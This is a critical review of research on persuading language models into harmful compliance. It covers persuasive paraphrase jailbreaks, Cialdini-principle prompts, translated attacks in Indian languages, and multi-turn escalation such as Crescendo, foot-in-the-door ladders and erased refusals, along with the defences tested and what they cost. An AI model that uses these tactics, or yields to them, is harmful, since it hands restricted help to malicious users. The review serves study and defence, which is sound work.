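| GPT-4 | 88% | 54% | 92% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0% | 4% | low |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 4% | low |

The equal budgets make this comparison fairer than most, but the paraphraser had an advantage because its training examples came from a scan that had already sent 33,600 prompts to GPT-3.5, one of the five targets.

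With 400 tries, even a weak attack can look strong. If every prompt had the same chance $p$ of working, a 92% success rate would need only

$$1-(1-p)^{400} = 0.92 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.6\%.$$

In practice the requests varied widely in difficulty. GPT-4 complied with 44 of the 50 within 120 prompts, and another 280 prompts per remaining request added only two. Most requests must have had a success rate per prompt well above 0.6%, and a few must have been almost impossible.

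More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly gives a 5 to one in 200 failed replies would have about an 87% chance of recording at least one false success over 400 failed replies. The Claude results are somewhat reassuring. Each Claude model received 6,000 prompts in the three-trial test (50 requests times 120), and the judge gave no reply a 5. The judge evidently doesn't give top scores to refusals, though it could still overrate replies that engage with the topic but reveal little.

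Zeng and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to persuade, since GPT-4 complied sooner than GPT-3.5. I wouldn't put much weight on that, because the two models differ by one request after three trials, and GPT-3.5 is more vulnerable by one request after ten trials.

They also suspect that Claude resisted because Anthropic trained it with feedback from an AI as well as from people, but they did not test this. Some other attacks in plain prose did work on Claude. When the same team combined 77 handwritten jailbreak templates, mostly fictional scenarios, with the 50 requests, 376 of the 3,850 prompts worked on Claude 2 (9.8%) and 16 on Claude 1 (0.4%). The persona prompts of Shah and colleagues also worked more often on Claude 2 than on the other models they tested.

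### Defences and what they cost

Several defences of the time did little against persuasion. Some randomly delete or change parts of a prompt and check whether the model's response changes. This can expose an optimised string, which tends to stop working when a few characters are wrong, but an argument in ordinary English still works with a few typos. Five defences that try to detect harmful prompts, including these, left the success rate on GPT-4 between 80% and 88%.

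Rewording the message, or splitting its words into odd fragments ("retokenising"), helped more. The team then designed three defences. One adds an instruction telling the model that it is not easily persuaded and knows right from wrong. The other two pass the target only a summary of the user's message. One of these uses GPT-4 to extract the core question, and the other uses a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to write the summary. The researchers measured ordinary usefulness with MT-Bench, a set of everyday tasks scored out of 10.

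| Defence | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Usefulness of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% | 8.97 |
| Rewording | 34% | 58% | 60% | 7.99 |
| Retokenising | 24% | 62% | 76% | 8.75 |
| Instruction to resist persuasion | 30% | 12% | 38% | 8.85 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 22% | 42% | 46% | 6.51 |
| Summary by fine-tuned model | 2% | 4% | 2% | 6.65 |

The fine-tuned summariser almost stops the attack but lowers GPT-4's usefulness score on MT-Bench by more than two points, and both Claude models' scores by a similar amount, presumably because summaries drop details that ordinary tasks need. The instruction to resist persuasion barely lowers the score, and it prevented most of the successful attacks on GPT-3.5. MT-Bench doesn't cover the users who stand to lose most from these defences, such as a nurse whose job is a legitimate reason to give a fuller answer.

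The 2% figure also reflects conditions that favoured the defence. The summariser was trained on 50 persuasive prompts paired with the plain requests behind them, taken from the same 230 used to train the paraphraser, so its training covered this attack's style. The attack was also not adapted to the defences. Still, the summariser stopped every handwritten template that had worked on Claude, though none of them were in its training data.

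The new defences also worked against other attacks. The instruction to resist persuasion cut the success rate of GCG, which adds gibberish to a request, from 86% to 0% on GPT-3.5. Zeng and colleagues suggest that all jailbreaks may therefore be forms of persuasion. A simpler explanation is that a summary drops gibberish because it isn't part of the question, and an instruction about right and wrong may make a model more cautious about everything.

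### Seven principles on six open models

Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and colleagues replaced the 40 techniques with psychologist Robert Cialdini's seven principles of influence: authority, reciprocity, commitment, social proof (doing what others do), liking, scarcity and unity (shared identity). A model without safety training rewrote each of AdvBench's 520 requests once per principle. A request counted as a success if any of its seven versions worked, whereas the original request was tried only once.

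That makes the comparison uneven, and the published rates show how much this could matter. The last column below gives the highest rate expected for plain requests with seven independent tries, assuming every request is equally likely to get through. The true rate would be lower because models tend to answer the same few requests each time.

| Model | Plain request, one try | Any of seven rewrites | Ceiling for seven plain tries |
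|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 71.7% | 78% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 27.7% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 45.8% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 30.4% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 66.0% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 29.4% | 5% |

Extra tries can't account for the gain on Llama 2, Gemma 3 and Phi-4. They could in principle account for all of it on the other three models, but only if those models were unusually inconsistent. The paper reports gains of 56% to 97%, calculated by dividing the increase by the persuasive rate. In percentage points, the gains are 26 to 52.

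PAIR beat the seven rewrites on five of the six models, often by a wide margin. On Llama 2 it reached 68%, against 28% for persuasion. Zeng and colleagues found the opposite order on the same model, but their attack had 120 prompts instead of seven, and the rewriting model and scoring also differed, so neither result shows which method is stronger.

The "fingerprint" in the title refers to differences between models. Scarcity had the most influence overall, followed by social proof, and reciprocity had the least. Authority came first for Gemma 3 and Phi-4 but last for Llama 3, while DeepSeek-R1 responded most to unity. These rankings use a score for how much harmful information a reply contains, which is better than counting refusals. But one model wrote all the prompts, with one version per request and principle. If it writes more convincing appeals to scarcity than to reciprocity, the overall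 ranking partly reflects its writing skill. Its writing skill can't explain why the order changes from model to model, since all six received the same prompts.

### Six techniques in four Indian languages

*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from English to Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. GPT-5.1 rewrote 300 harmful questions from the collection that Shen and colleagues used to test shared jailbreaks, applying six of the original 40 techniques. Google Translate then put the results into the four languages, giving 7,200 prompts.

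Across all ten risk categories, four of the five smaller open models gave harmful replies to between 69% and 78% of the prompts. The fifth, Nanda, which was built mainly for Hindi and English, gave them to 39%. The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini only on physical harm, where their harmful reply rates averaged 46.8% and 46.1%. The four more vulnerable small models ranged from 75% to 83% in that category, so this comparison does not support the idea that stronger models are easier to persuade.

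The 46% is not directly comparable with the earlier 92%, because it is the share of single prompts that worked, while the 92% counts requests that succeeded at least once in up to 400 tries. A rate of 46% is high for single prompts, but Mondal and colleagues set a lower bar for success. They counted scores of 4 as well as 5, and a 4 means that the reply contained forbidden content without fully carrying out the request. Some GPT-4o-mini replies also seem to be missing. Each technique had 30 questions per language, but one of the published rates, 15.79%, matches 3 out of 19 and no whole number out of 30. Both models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

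The researchers also sent the plain questions to three of the smaller models. Persuasion raised the success rate by an average of 39 percentage points on Qwen3 8B, 32 on Gemma 3 4B and 11 on Llama 3.1 8B. The increase was smallest on Llama because it already answered many of the plain questions in these languages, including over 60% in Marathi and Punjabi, compared with 27% in English. A high success rate in a translated test can therefore be due as much to limited safety training in that language as to persuasion.

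The language also affects how well a model can comply. Punjabi had the lowest average success rate, but when the researchers told a model to respond in English to Punjabi prompts about illegal activity, the success rate rose from 69% to 82%. Some of the apparent safety in Punjabi therefore came from the model's poor command of the language.

Authority endorsement and logical appeal again ranked highest, averaging 71% and 69% across models, and confirmation bias ranked last at 57%. Some results differed widely from these averages. On Sarvam-M, an Indian model, authority endorsement was the best technique in Bengali (83%) and the worst in English (33%).

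### Is it still the same request?

All three studies compare a plain request with a persuasive rewrite. A rewrite can change what the user asks for as well as how they ask, and a model may answer the new version simply because it is milder.

In some of the examples printed by Zeng and colleagues, the paraphraser changed the substance of the request. A request for tips on defrauding old people became a question about how a famous email scam works, and GPT-3.5 replied with the sort of description that appears in consumer warnings. A request for a racist joke became a request to analyse such jokes and rewrite them without the racism. Zeng and colleagues count both as successful jailbreaks. Other rewrites kept the substance, such as one that still asked for the steps of a Ponzi scheme.

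To check the quality of the rewrites, three annotators reviewed 240 prompts from the first scan and judged 223 of them (93%) accurate. The paper describes this as the share that applied the right technique, and gives no separate figure for how many preserved the original request. The sample also included both successful and unsuccessful prompts. If milder versions of a request succeed more often, they will be over-represented among the successes, which were the only prompts the second paraphraser learned from. It may therefore have learned to soften requests as well as to argue for them.

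A strict judge can catch some replies that answer only a softened version of the request. GPT-4 scored the replies against the original request, so these should have fallen short of a 5. The scam and joke examples suggest that some didn't. However, when Nguyen and colleagues scored persuasive paraphrases with a rubric that rewards specific and convincing answers, about half still passed, so many of the replies had real content.

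The checks in *IndicSafeEval* mostly concern translation. Native speakers rated how well the translations preserved the harmful intent of the English prompts (4.7 out of 5 on average), but these ratings don't show whether the English rewrites had already drifted from the original questions. The researchers compared the 120 examples they gave GPT-5.1 to imitate with the original questions, but that comparison didn't cover the 1,800 rewrites it then produced.

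The missing measurement is easy to state. Let $P$ be the success rate, and compare the original request in plain form with a softened request in persuasive form:

$$P_{\text{soft, persuasive}} - P_{\text{original, plain}} = \underbrace{(P_{\text{soft, plain}} - P_{\text{original, plain}})}_{\text{milder request}} + \underbrace{(P_{\text{soft, persuasive}} - P_{\text{soft, plain}})}_{\text{persuasion}}$$

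None of the three studies was designed to measure $P_{\text{soft, plain}}$, the success rate of the softened request without the persuasion, but a test of one defence gives a rough estimate. When GPT-4 reduced each persuasive prompt to its core question, the attack still succeeded on 42% of requests for GPT-3.5 and 46% for GPT-4, down from 94% and 92%. GPT-3.5 had refused every plain request in the first scan, though those were different requests. If these figures are taken at face value, nearly half of the successes on these two models needed only the core question.

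That estimate is rough and probably too high, because a summary can keep part of the justification along with the question. The fine-tuned summariser can't provide a better one, because it was trained to restore the original harmful request. The corresponding figure for Llama 2 was 22%, so the share due to milder wording may vary considerably between models. Properly separating the effect of milder wording from that of the social cue requires control prompts that contain exactly the same request and differ only in that cue.

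## A controlled test of seven principles of influence

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), published in *PNAS* in May 2026, reports an experiment that comes closer to this comparison than the paraphrasing studies did. The researchers asked three commercial models how to make regulated drugs and related chemicals. They kept each substance the same and changed the social cue around the question. The project began when Dan Shapiro, an entrepreneur, tried social psychology on ChatGPT, GeekWire reported. He and researchers at the Wharton business school recruited Cialdini to help test his seven principles.

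### The seven principles

Cialdini's list comes from research on how people get others to say yes. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, a pilot for the later experiment, summarise the human evidence for each principle:

- **Authority:** people defer to experts and officials. Nurses in a 1966 study followed improper medical orders more often when the caller claimed to be a doctor.
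- **Commitment:** people try to stay consistent with what they have already said or done. Foot-in-the-door relies on this.
- **Liking:** people cooperate more with those they like, and praise or similarity encourages liking.
- **Reciprocity:** people return favours, and even a small gift makes them readier to agree to a later request.
- **Scarcity:** things seem more valuable when they are rare or about to run out, which is why advertisements mention deadlines.
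- **Social proof:** people judge what is appropriate by looking at what others like them do.
- **Unity:** people favour those who share an identity with them, such as family members or fellow citizens.

### Matched prompts and 126,000 conversations

The team started from the US government's lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals, grouped the substances by pharmacological type and asked the models for help with each one without using persuasion. They then picked six substances, each of a different type, that the models had sometimes helped with and sometimes refused.

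For each principle, they wrote a prompt containing the cue and a matched control of similar length, tone and context that leaves the cue out or weakens it. Without the control, they couldn't tell whether a persuasive message did better because of the cue, or because it was longer or gave the question a more innocent setting.

They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times:

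$$3 \times 6 \times 7 \times 2 \times 500 = 126{,}000$$

For each principle, 9,000 conversations included the cue and 9,000 did not. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, so they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

Newer models often hedge, so the researchers used three levels of compliance instead of a yes or no. A refusal counts as no compliance. A reply counts as partial compliance if it names ingredients but withholds key details such as quantities or temperatures, and as full compliance if it describes a substantive procedure with specific figures. The scale does not require the chemistry to be correct.

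Another language model scored the replies, and two people independently scored a sample to check it. The correlation between human and machine scores was about 0.73, where 1 would be perfect. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, puts the sample at 70 of the 126,000 conversations, which is too few to include even one from most of the 252 combinations. The correlation also shows only that the model and the people tended to rank replies in the same order, so it could be high even if the model's scores were consistently one level too lenient.

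These weaknesses affect the rates more than the comparison. If the judge makes the same kinds of mistake in both conditions, the error formula of Chouldechova and colleagues, applied to each condition and subtracted, gives

$$\text{measured gain} = (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}) \times \text{true gain}.$$

The factor in brackets is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, so mistakes of this sort make persuasion look weaker than it is. The judge would exaggerate the effect only if it were more lenient towards replies to persuasive prompts than towards replies to controls.

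### How much persuasion added

Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. Both figures count partial as well as full help, according to Dolan, so they don't measure how often a model gave a complete procedure. The first three columns of figures below come from the published rates, and the odds ratios are calculated from them.

| Principle | Matched control | With the cue | Gain in points | Odds ratio |
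|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 5.5 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 2.7 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 2.4 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 1.6 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 1.5 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 1.4 |
| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 | 1.9 |

Commitment accounts for 36 of the 110 points in the gain column, about a third. The other six principles gained 12 points on average.

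Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, took the overall rates to mean that a persuasive prompt could "more than double the odds" of compliance. The pooled figures fall just short of that:

$$\frac{0.513/0.487}{0.353/0.647} \approx 1.9$$

The phrase is technically close to right, because the odds ratios for the individual principles average about 2.1. (Pooling groups with different baselines tends to pull an odds ratio towards 1.) But most readers will take "odds" to mean "chance", and the chance of compliance rose by only 45%.

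The magazine also highlighted one request on which Claude Haiku 4.5 complied 6% of the time when the person asking was a stranger and 66% of the time when she was a sister. That 60-point gain is far from typical, since the average gain from the unity cue was 22 points across 18 combinations of model and substance.

Meincke and colleagues also compared the conditions separately for each model and principle. All 21 differences favoured persuasion, and 19 were statistically significant. The consistency across models is stronger evidence than the significance, because with 3,000 conversations per condition, a difference of two or three percentage points is significant if the conversations count as independent.

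Repeating a prompt 500 times gives a precise estimate for that prompt but a much less certain one for the principle behind it, because each principle has only one pair of prompts. For the prompts used, sampling error on the 16-point gain is only about half a point either way. If the seven pairs are treated as a sample of all the pairs the team might have written, a rough 95% interval runs from 6 to 26 points, so the effect is still clearly positive but its size is uncertain.

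It made sense to choose substances that models sometimes refuse to help with and sometimes don't, because requests that models always refuse or always answer leave little room to see an effect. Both conditions used the same selection, so it can't have created the difference between them. But it may make the gain in percentage points look larger than it would be on requests that models refuse more firmly. If persuasion multiplied the odds of compliance by 1.9 everywhere, a baseline of 35% would rise to about 51%, but a baseline of 1% would rise only to 1.9%. Nobody has shown that the odds ratio stays constant, so the effect on the most strongly refused requests could be smaller or larger than that.

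### Why the pilot found a larger effect

The pilot, released in July 2025, found that persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%, a gain of 39 points. It is tempting to conclude that models became much harder to persuade within a year. Almost everything else about the experiment changed as well:

| | 2025 pilot | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash |
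| Reasoning before the answer | No | Yes |
| Requests | One insult, one regulated drug | Six regulated substances |
| How chosen | By hand | From official lists, after a baseline test |
| Scoring | Yes or no | Three levels |
| Conversations | 28,000 | 126,000 |
| Compliance without and with the cue | 33.3%, 72.0% | 35.3%, 51.3% |

The prompts were largely new too. Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller gain partly to the model and partly to the request. They describe the pilot's request as easier because it asked for an insult. But half the pilot conversations were about a drug, and persuasion worked about as well on those, with a gain of 38 points compared with 39 for the insult. In the control condition, GPT-4o mini complied more often with the drug question (38.5%) than with the insult request (28.1%).

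The choice of requests probably mattered. When the team repeated the pilot on the same model with three more insults and two more drugs, in another 70,000 conversations, the average gain fell to 28 points.

The researchers also ran the pilot prompts on GPT-4o, a larger model of the same generation as GPT-4o mini that also does not reason before answering. Of 49 combinations of request and principle, 12 had full compliance even without persuasion, and 10 had none with or without it. On the remaining 27, persuasion raised compliance from 23% to 33%. Averaged over all 49, the gain was at most 6 percentage points, because the other 22 had no room to rise or did not change. The large effect found on GPT-4o mini had mostly disappeared on GPT-4o.

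### What reasoning changed

Persuasion still worked on average against reasoning models, which think before they answer, although Meincke and colleagues conclude that these models are more resistant than older ones. The models sometimes recognized the tactic in their written reasoning. When a prompt used praise, one model remarked that the user was trying to "butter me up."

The experiment supports the claim that reasoning models are "not immune" far better than the claim that they are "more resistant". Every conversation had reasoning enabled, so the experiment doesn't compare a model that reasons with the same model answering immediately. The comparison with the pilot can't isolate the effect of reasoning either, and the GPT-4o result suggests that a model can show a smaller gain without reasoning. A fair test would run the same prompts on the same models with reasoning on and off.

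The authors also suggest that the susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning, but a cue could also work through that reasoning. A model told that a topic is standard course material might reason that an answer would do no harm, and then comply. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the cue appears among the models' stated reasons for answering, and whether removing it from the reasoning changes the outcome.

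Shapiro and his co-author Lennart Meincke told Dolan that compliance falls sharply when a newer model detects a tactic. They compared this to people who resist once they realise that someone is trying to influence them. To avoid detection, the researchers made the time pressure in the scarcity prompt look like a routine technical detail. The need for such adjustments makes it harder to accept their claim that a malicious user needs no special expertise. The principles are common knowledge, but even a team that included Cialdini had to adapt its prompts to the models.

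### A control prompt has effects of its own

Compliance with the seven control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, although all concerned the same six substances. This 38-percentage-point difference is larger than the increase in compliance from any of the seven cues.

The control for commitment is the bare question, so it can serve as a second baseline. The models complied with it 47% of the time. Only the persuasive prompts for commitment (83%), social proof (76%) and scarcity (63%) did better. The other four did worse, including unity at 45% and authority at 35%. Without commitment, the persuasive prompts averaged 46%, so on average those six principles did no better than the bare question.

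This doesn't contradict the published result. The matched control shows that changing the cue changes the model's answer. Comparing the cue with the bare question tests whether it helps someone who wants the information, and for four of the seven prompts it doesn't. That second comparison is the relevant one for Meincke and colleagues' warning that well-known tactics raise compliance for malicious users.

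The unity pair contrasts a request from a sister with one from a stranger. The sister's 45% is close to the 47% for the bare question, while the stranger's 23% is far below it. Kinship may have made the models more helpful, or the scene with a stranger may have made them more guarded and kinship cancelled this out. The authority control also has a stranger asking, and its 25% is similarly low. The social proof control already presents the subject as ordinary course material, which may explain why it has the highest baseline of all, and the persuasive version adds to that cue.

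In the pilot, compliance varied widely even without the persuasion techniques. On the drug request, GPT-4o mini complied with 0.7% of the bare questions and 99.9% of the control prompts for liking, in which the user admires humanity instead of the model. This left almost no room for flattery to increase compliance, which was 99.6% when the user praised the model. On the insult request, compliance with the control prompts ranged from 2.1% to 90.4%.

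If neutral wording can move compliance by 99 points, a change of 10 or 20 points after adding a cue could come from some accidental feature of the sentence. The best evidence against this is that compliance rose for all seven principles. Accidental changes would lower compliance about as often as they raised it, so seven increases would happen by luck only once in 128 times. That argument is weaker if the researchers adjusted the prompts until they worked, and they did at least some adjusting. Researchers could settle the question by using several independently written prompt pairs for each principle, fixed before anyone tried them on a model.

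### What the commitment prompt adds

Commitment had the largest effect in both studies. In the persuasive version, the user first asks about a related substance that the model will discuss, then asks the restricted question after the model answers. In the control, the user asks only the restricted question.

The two versions therefore differ in more than commitment. In the commitment version, the conversation before the restricted question already contains technical material on a closely related subject, in the format the next answer would need. A model might continue that pattern without having anything like a wish to be consistent.

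The reciprocity prompt helps to separate these possibilities. Both versions of it also contain instructions for a related, easier substance, but the user provides them. The versions differ in how much trouble the user claims to have taken. The models complied 24% and 31% of the time, well below the rate for the bare question, so related technical content from the user was not enough to raise compliance. It seems to matter that the model wrote the earlier answer itself, though the comparison is indirect and the reciprocity prompt differs in other ways too.

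A completed exchange isn't enough by itself either. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the same three models on requests to single out an institution for criticism. All three complied less often after first answering a harmless factual question on the topic. Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance fell from 29.8% to 0.3%. Those requests were for opinions rather than chemistry, so the result may not carry over, but it suggests that the first request has to resemble the second, as it did in the commitment prompt.

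This fits the human principle fairly well, since a person who has agreed to something small becomes more likely to agree to more of the same. It also fits the simpler idea that a model continues the pattern of the conversation so far. Psychologists have already debated these two explanations for GPT-4o, whose stated opinions shifted to match an essay it had just written. Critics called the shifts "context window effects", meaning that the earlier text influenced the later text. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, who ran the original study, answered that they had only claimed that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and that new data invalidated the critics' evidence. The pilot cites their original study as a sign that models share human biases, so the dispute applies to the pilot too.

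### How far "parahuman" fits

Meincke and colleagues use the word "parahuman" for AI that acts in ways that closely mimic human motivation and behaviour. They don't claim that models have feelings or consciousness. They suspect that models learned these responses from human text and from feedback that rewards socially agreeable answers, but say they don't know exactly why persuasion works.

The term has some merit as a description of behaviour, because cues that sway people also swayed three models from three companies, in the expected direction each time. The pilot study described its findings as an existence proof. That is a fair description of both studies, because they show that persuasion can change whether a model complies.

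The phrase "closely mimic" is harder to defend. The authors estimate that the pilot's effects were about ten times as large as is typical in social science experiments. Few techniques raise people's agreement from under 1% to 100%, as commitment did with the model for the drug request in the pilot. A model that responded to the same cues as people but with very different strength would be human-like only in a loose sense.

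Four of the 2026 prompt pairs also give the model the role of a student, and in the authority and unity pairs, a character in the scene then asks the question. To continue such a scene believably, the model has to know that students tend to respect famous scientists and help their sisters. A novelist could use the same knowledge without being easily persuaded, so compliance with these prompts may not show that the model itself was persuaded. The pilot partly answers this objection, because its unity prompt for the insult addressed the model directly, without a role, and still raised compliance from 2.1% to 46.5%. However, that result was on GPT-4o mini, and the later experiment has no equivalent check.

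Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model becomes likelier to comply when told that a survey of people recommends it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. People respond to social proof from others who are similar to them, so a model that regarded other AIs as its peers should respond to a survey of AIs. This one apparently didn't, which fits a habit learned from human text better than a sense of belonging to a group. The pilot is not entirely consistent with this claim. Its social-proof prompt for the insult described how other language models had behaved, and raising the share said to have complied from 8% to 92% increased compliance from 90.4% to 95.8%.

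Studies also disagree on which principles work best, though they might agree if models had a stable human-like psychology. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam ranked commitment fifth or sixth of the seven on each of their six open models, and scarcity first overall. In the Wharton experiment, commitment came first by a wide margin and scarcity was among the weaker cues. Reciprocity did poorly in both. The results for commitment may differ because the earlier study fit it into a single message, while the Wharton team had the model actually agree to something first.

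Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles because each one's effect varied substantially with its wording. They also tested only English prompts and note that small changes in phrasing might alter the results. These caveats fit poorly with their conclusion that persuadability is a property of language models "as a class", which they draw from three models that are all smaller, cheaper members of their makers' ranges. When Jordan tried a different human technique on nine models, it raised compliance on some and lowered it on others.

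## Pressure across several turns: escalation, retreat and insistence

Commitment, the strongest cue in the Wharton experiment, needed a conversation, and many other attacks also spread their pressure over several messages, or turns.

A chat model has no memory of a conversation apart from its text. Each time the user writes, the software hands the model everything both sides have written so far, and the model continues it. If $H_{t-1}$ is the conversation up to that point and $u_t$ is the user's new message, the model draws its next reply $r_t$ from

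$$p(r_t \mid H_{t-1}, u_t).$$

The model's own earlier replies are part of $H_{t-1}$. In human text, someone who has answered five questions on a subject usually answers the sixth, so a model that predicts text well tends to do the same. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this tendency to follow patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text the model wrote itself.

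Refusals stay in the text too, and they usually make later compliance less likely. Jordan cites a test by Singhania and colleagues (2025) in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. Part of that gap is probably because models refuse harder requests more often at the start. But Wei and colleagues (2023) made attacks fail more often by inserting invented refusals into the text, so the refusal itself seems to matter.

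An attacker therefore wants a conversation history in which the model keeps agreeing. Some chat interfaces make this easy by letting users edit and resend a message, which deletes the refusal. The two best-known escalation attacks both do something similar. A salesman cannot make a customer forget a refusal, so the comparison with human persuasion is already loose.

### What the techniques do to people

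In Freedman and Fraser's classic foot-in-the-door study (1966), people who had displayed a small sign in favour of safe driving were much more willing to put up a large, obtrusive one later.

Door-in-the-face works in the opposite direction, with the requester asking for too much, being refused, and then asking for what they wanted all along. In the original field experiment by Cialdini and colleagues (1975), 50.0% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing the larger one, compared with 16.7% of those who received only the smaller request.

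That is an odds ratio of 5, but later studies found a much smaller effect. In the reviews that Jordan collects, the average correlation lies between 0.07 and 0.15. The odds ratio in one review is 1.46, which would raise agreement from 16.7% to about 23%. The technique works best when the same person makes both requests without a delay and for a good cause, and an outrageous opening request can backfire. Psychologists still disagree about why it works. Some think people feel obliged to return a concession, while others attribute the effect to guilt or to the contrast between the two requests.

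### Escalation

In Crescendo, an attack by Russinovich and colleagues, the user opens with a harmless question related to the goal, then repeatedly asks the model to build on what it has just written, so the user's messages contain little that a filter could flag. The team tried it by hand on seven models with ten tasks each, allowing up to four attempts per task. It worked in 69 of the 70 cases, although in two of them a separate filter caught the output. Only two of the tasks asked for instructions for making something dangerous or illegal. Others, such as a profane rant about inflation and a story with a stabbing, asked for content that is not among the most restricted.

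*Foot In The Door* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) used the foot-in-the-door technique in an automatic attack and explained jailbreaks by the human wish to be consistent. *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extended the technique by having an assistant model write a ladder of twelve requests that leads from something harmless to the real goal. When the target refuses a step, the attack deletes that request from the history. It then either adds an easier step in between or presses the target to make its last answer fit the last remaining request more closely.

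This attack succeeded on 94% of one set of 100 requests and 91% of another set of 80, with three attempts per request and about 16 queries on average. These figures are averages over seven models, the newest from 2024. The best rival multi-turn attack reached 59% and 55%.

Both results measure whole procedures, including retries and erased refusals, so they don't isolate the effect of gradual escalation. A long conversation might weaken refusals whatever it is about. *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (2026) tested this on four models by comparing a direct request, an escalating conversation, and a conversation of similar length that didn't build towards the goal. The conversation without escalation did about as well as the direct request, so length alone seems to add little. The escalating conversation did better on every model.

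Some jailbreaks credited to a multi-turn conversation need only one turn. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an attacker model had up to ten rounds in each of 15 conversations. Four attacks succeeded, three of them in the first round. In the other, the target model refused, then answered after the attacker changed its approach.

*Pattern Enhanced Multi-Turn Jailbreaking* compared five kinds of conversation, such as sharing a personal experience, seeking information and solving a problem. Across twelve older models, the most successful kind for each model worked on 37% to 95% of requests, and at least one of the five worked on 75% to 100%. The most successful kind varied by model, and the researchers note that the five tended to succeed on different requests. They take this as evidence that each exploits a different weakness.

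Repeating a single kind might have produced a similar spread, though. On Claude 3 Haiku, the best kind succeeded on 36.7% of requests, and at least one of the five succeeded on 75%. Five independent tries at 36.7% would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. Each kind got only one try per request, so chance could explain much of the spread. The study's experiments with defences are better evidence that the kinds differ. When the researchers fine-tuned models to resist particular kinds of conversation, success fell by 15 to 32 percentage points more for those kinds than for the others.

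Crescendo did much worse in a recent comparison. In *Before the Script, Set the Stage*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an automated version against six newer models, including GPT-5.1, with 80 requests and one strict judge. It succeeded between 10.0% and 22.5% of the time, with an average of 15.7%. Better models alone can't explain the fall, because the tasks, the judge and the person or program running the attack had also changed since 2024. The same six models were still vulnerable to a multi-turn attack that the team developed, which searches for effective combinations of social cues and succeeded 79.2% of the time on average.

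This kind of discrepancy is common. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that most multi-turn attacks come as complete packages, each with its own budget, judge and retry rule. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) avoids comparing their published rates.

Defences that work on single messages may also fail in conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined a model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal activity behind harmful output. In earlier tests, unfamiliar single-turn attacks succeeded against this defence 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks were scored as successful 54.2% of the time. The scoring model's judgements didn't always match the researchers' criteria for success, so they also carried out five attacks by hand to make sure the results met those criteria.

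### Retreat after a refusal

Until recently, researchers had paid little attention to what happens when a model refuses a request and the user then asks for less. Zeng and colleagues wrote each door-in-the-face prompt as a single message, so the model had no chance to refuse a larger request first. Jordan's experiment includes the refusal and keeps it in the conversation.

The 60 test questions each ask for one negative opinion about a type of real institution, such as which airline or funeral company most deserves a certain criticism. The larger version asks the model to rank every institution of that type, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagrees. Each conversation ends with the same small question, which the model receives in one of four ways:

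- directly, with nothing before it
- after a harmless factual question about the same type of institution
- after a larger request about an unrelated type of institution, which the model is expected to refuse
- after the larger version of the same question, which it is also expected to refuse

Jordan ran each combination ten times in August 2026 on nine production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Two judge models, neither from the target model's company, labelled every final reply without knowing which model or condition it came from. A reply counted as compliance only if both judges labelled it that way. A person also labelled a sample of 100 replies. The judges agreed with each other on 89 of them, and the person's label matched theirs on 91% of those 89.

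| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After an unrelated larger request | After the larger version | Change from direct, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 |
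| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% | −2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The column for unrelated requests comes from a second set of conversations. The direct and retreat rates in that set were within about two points of those shown. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash are too small to distinguish from chance, but the other seven are statistically significant.

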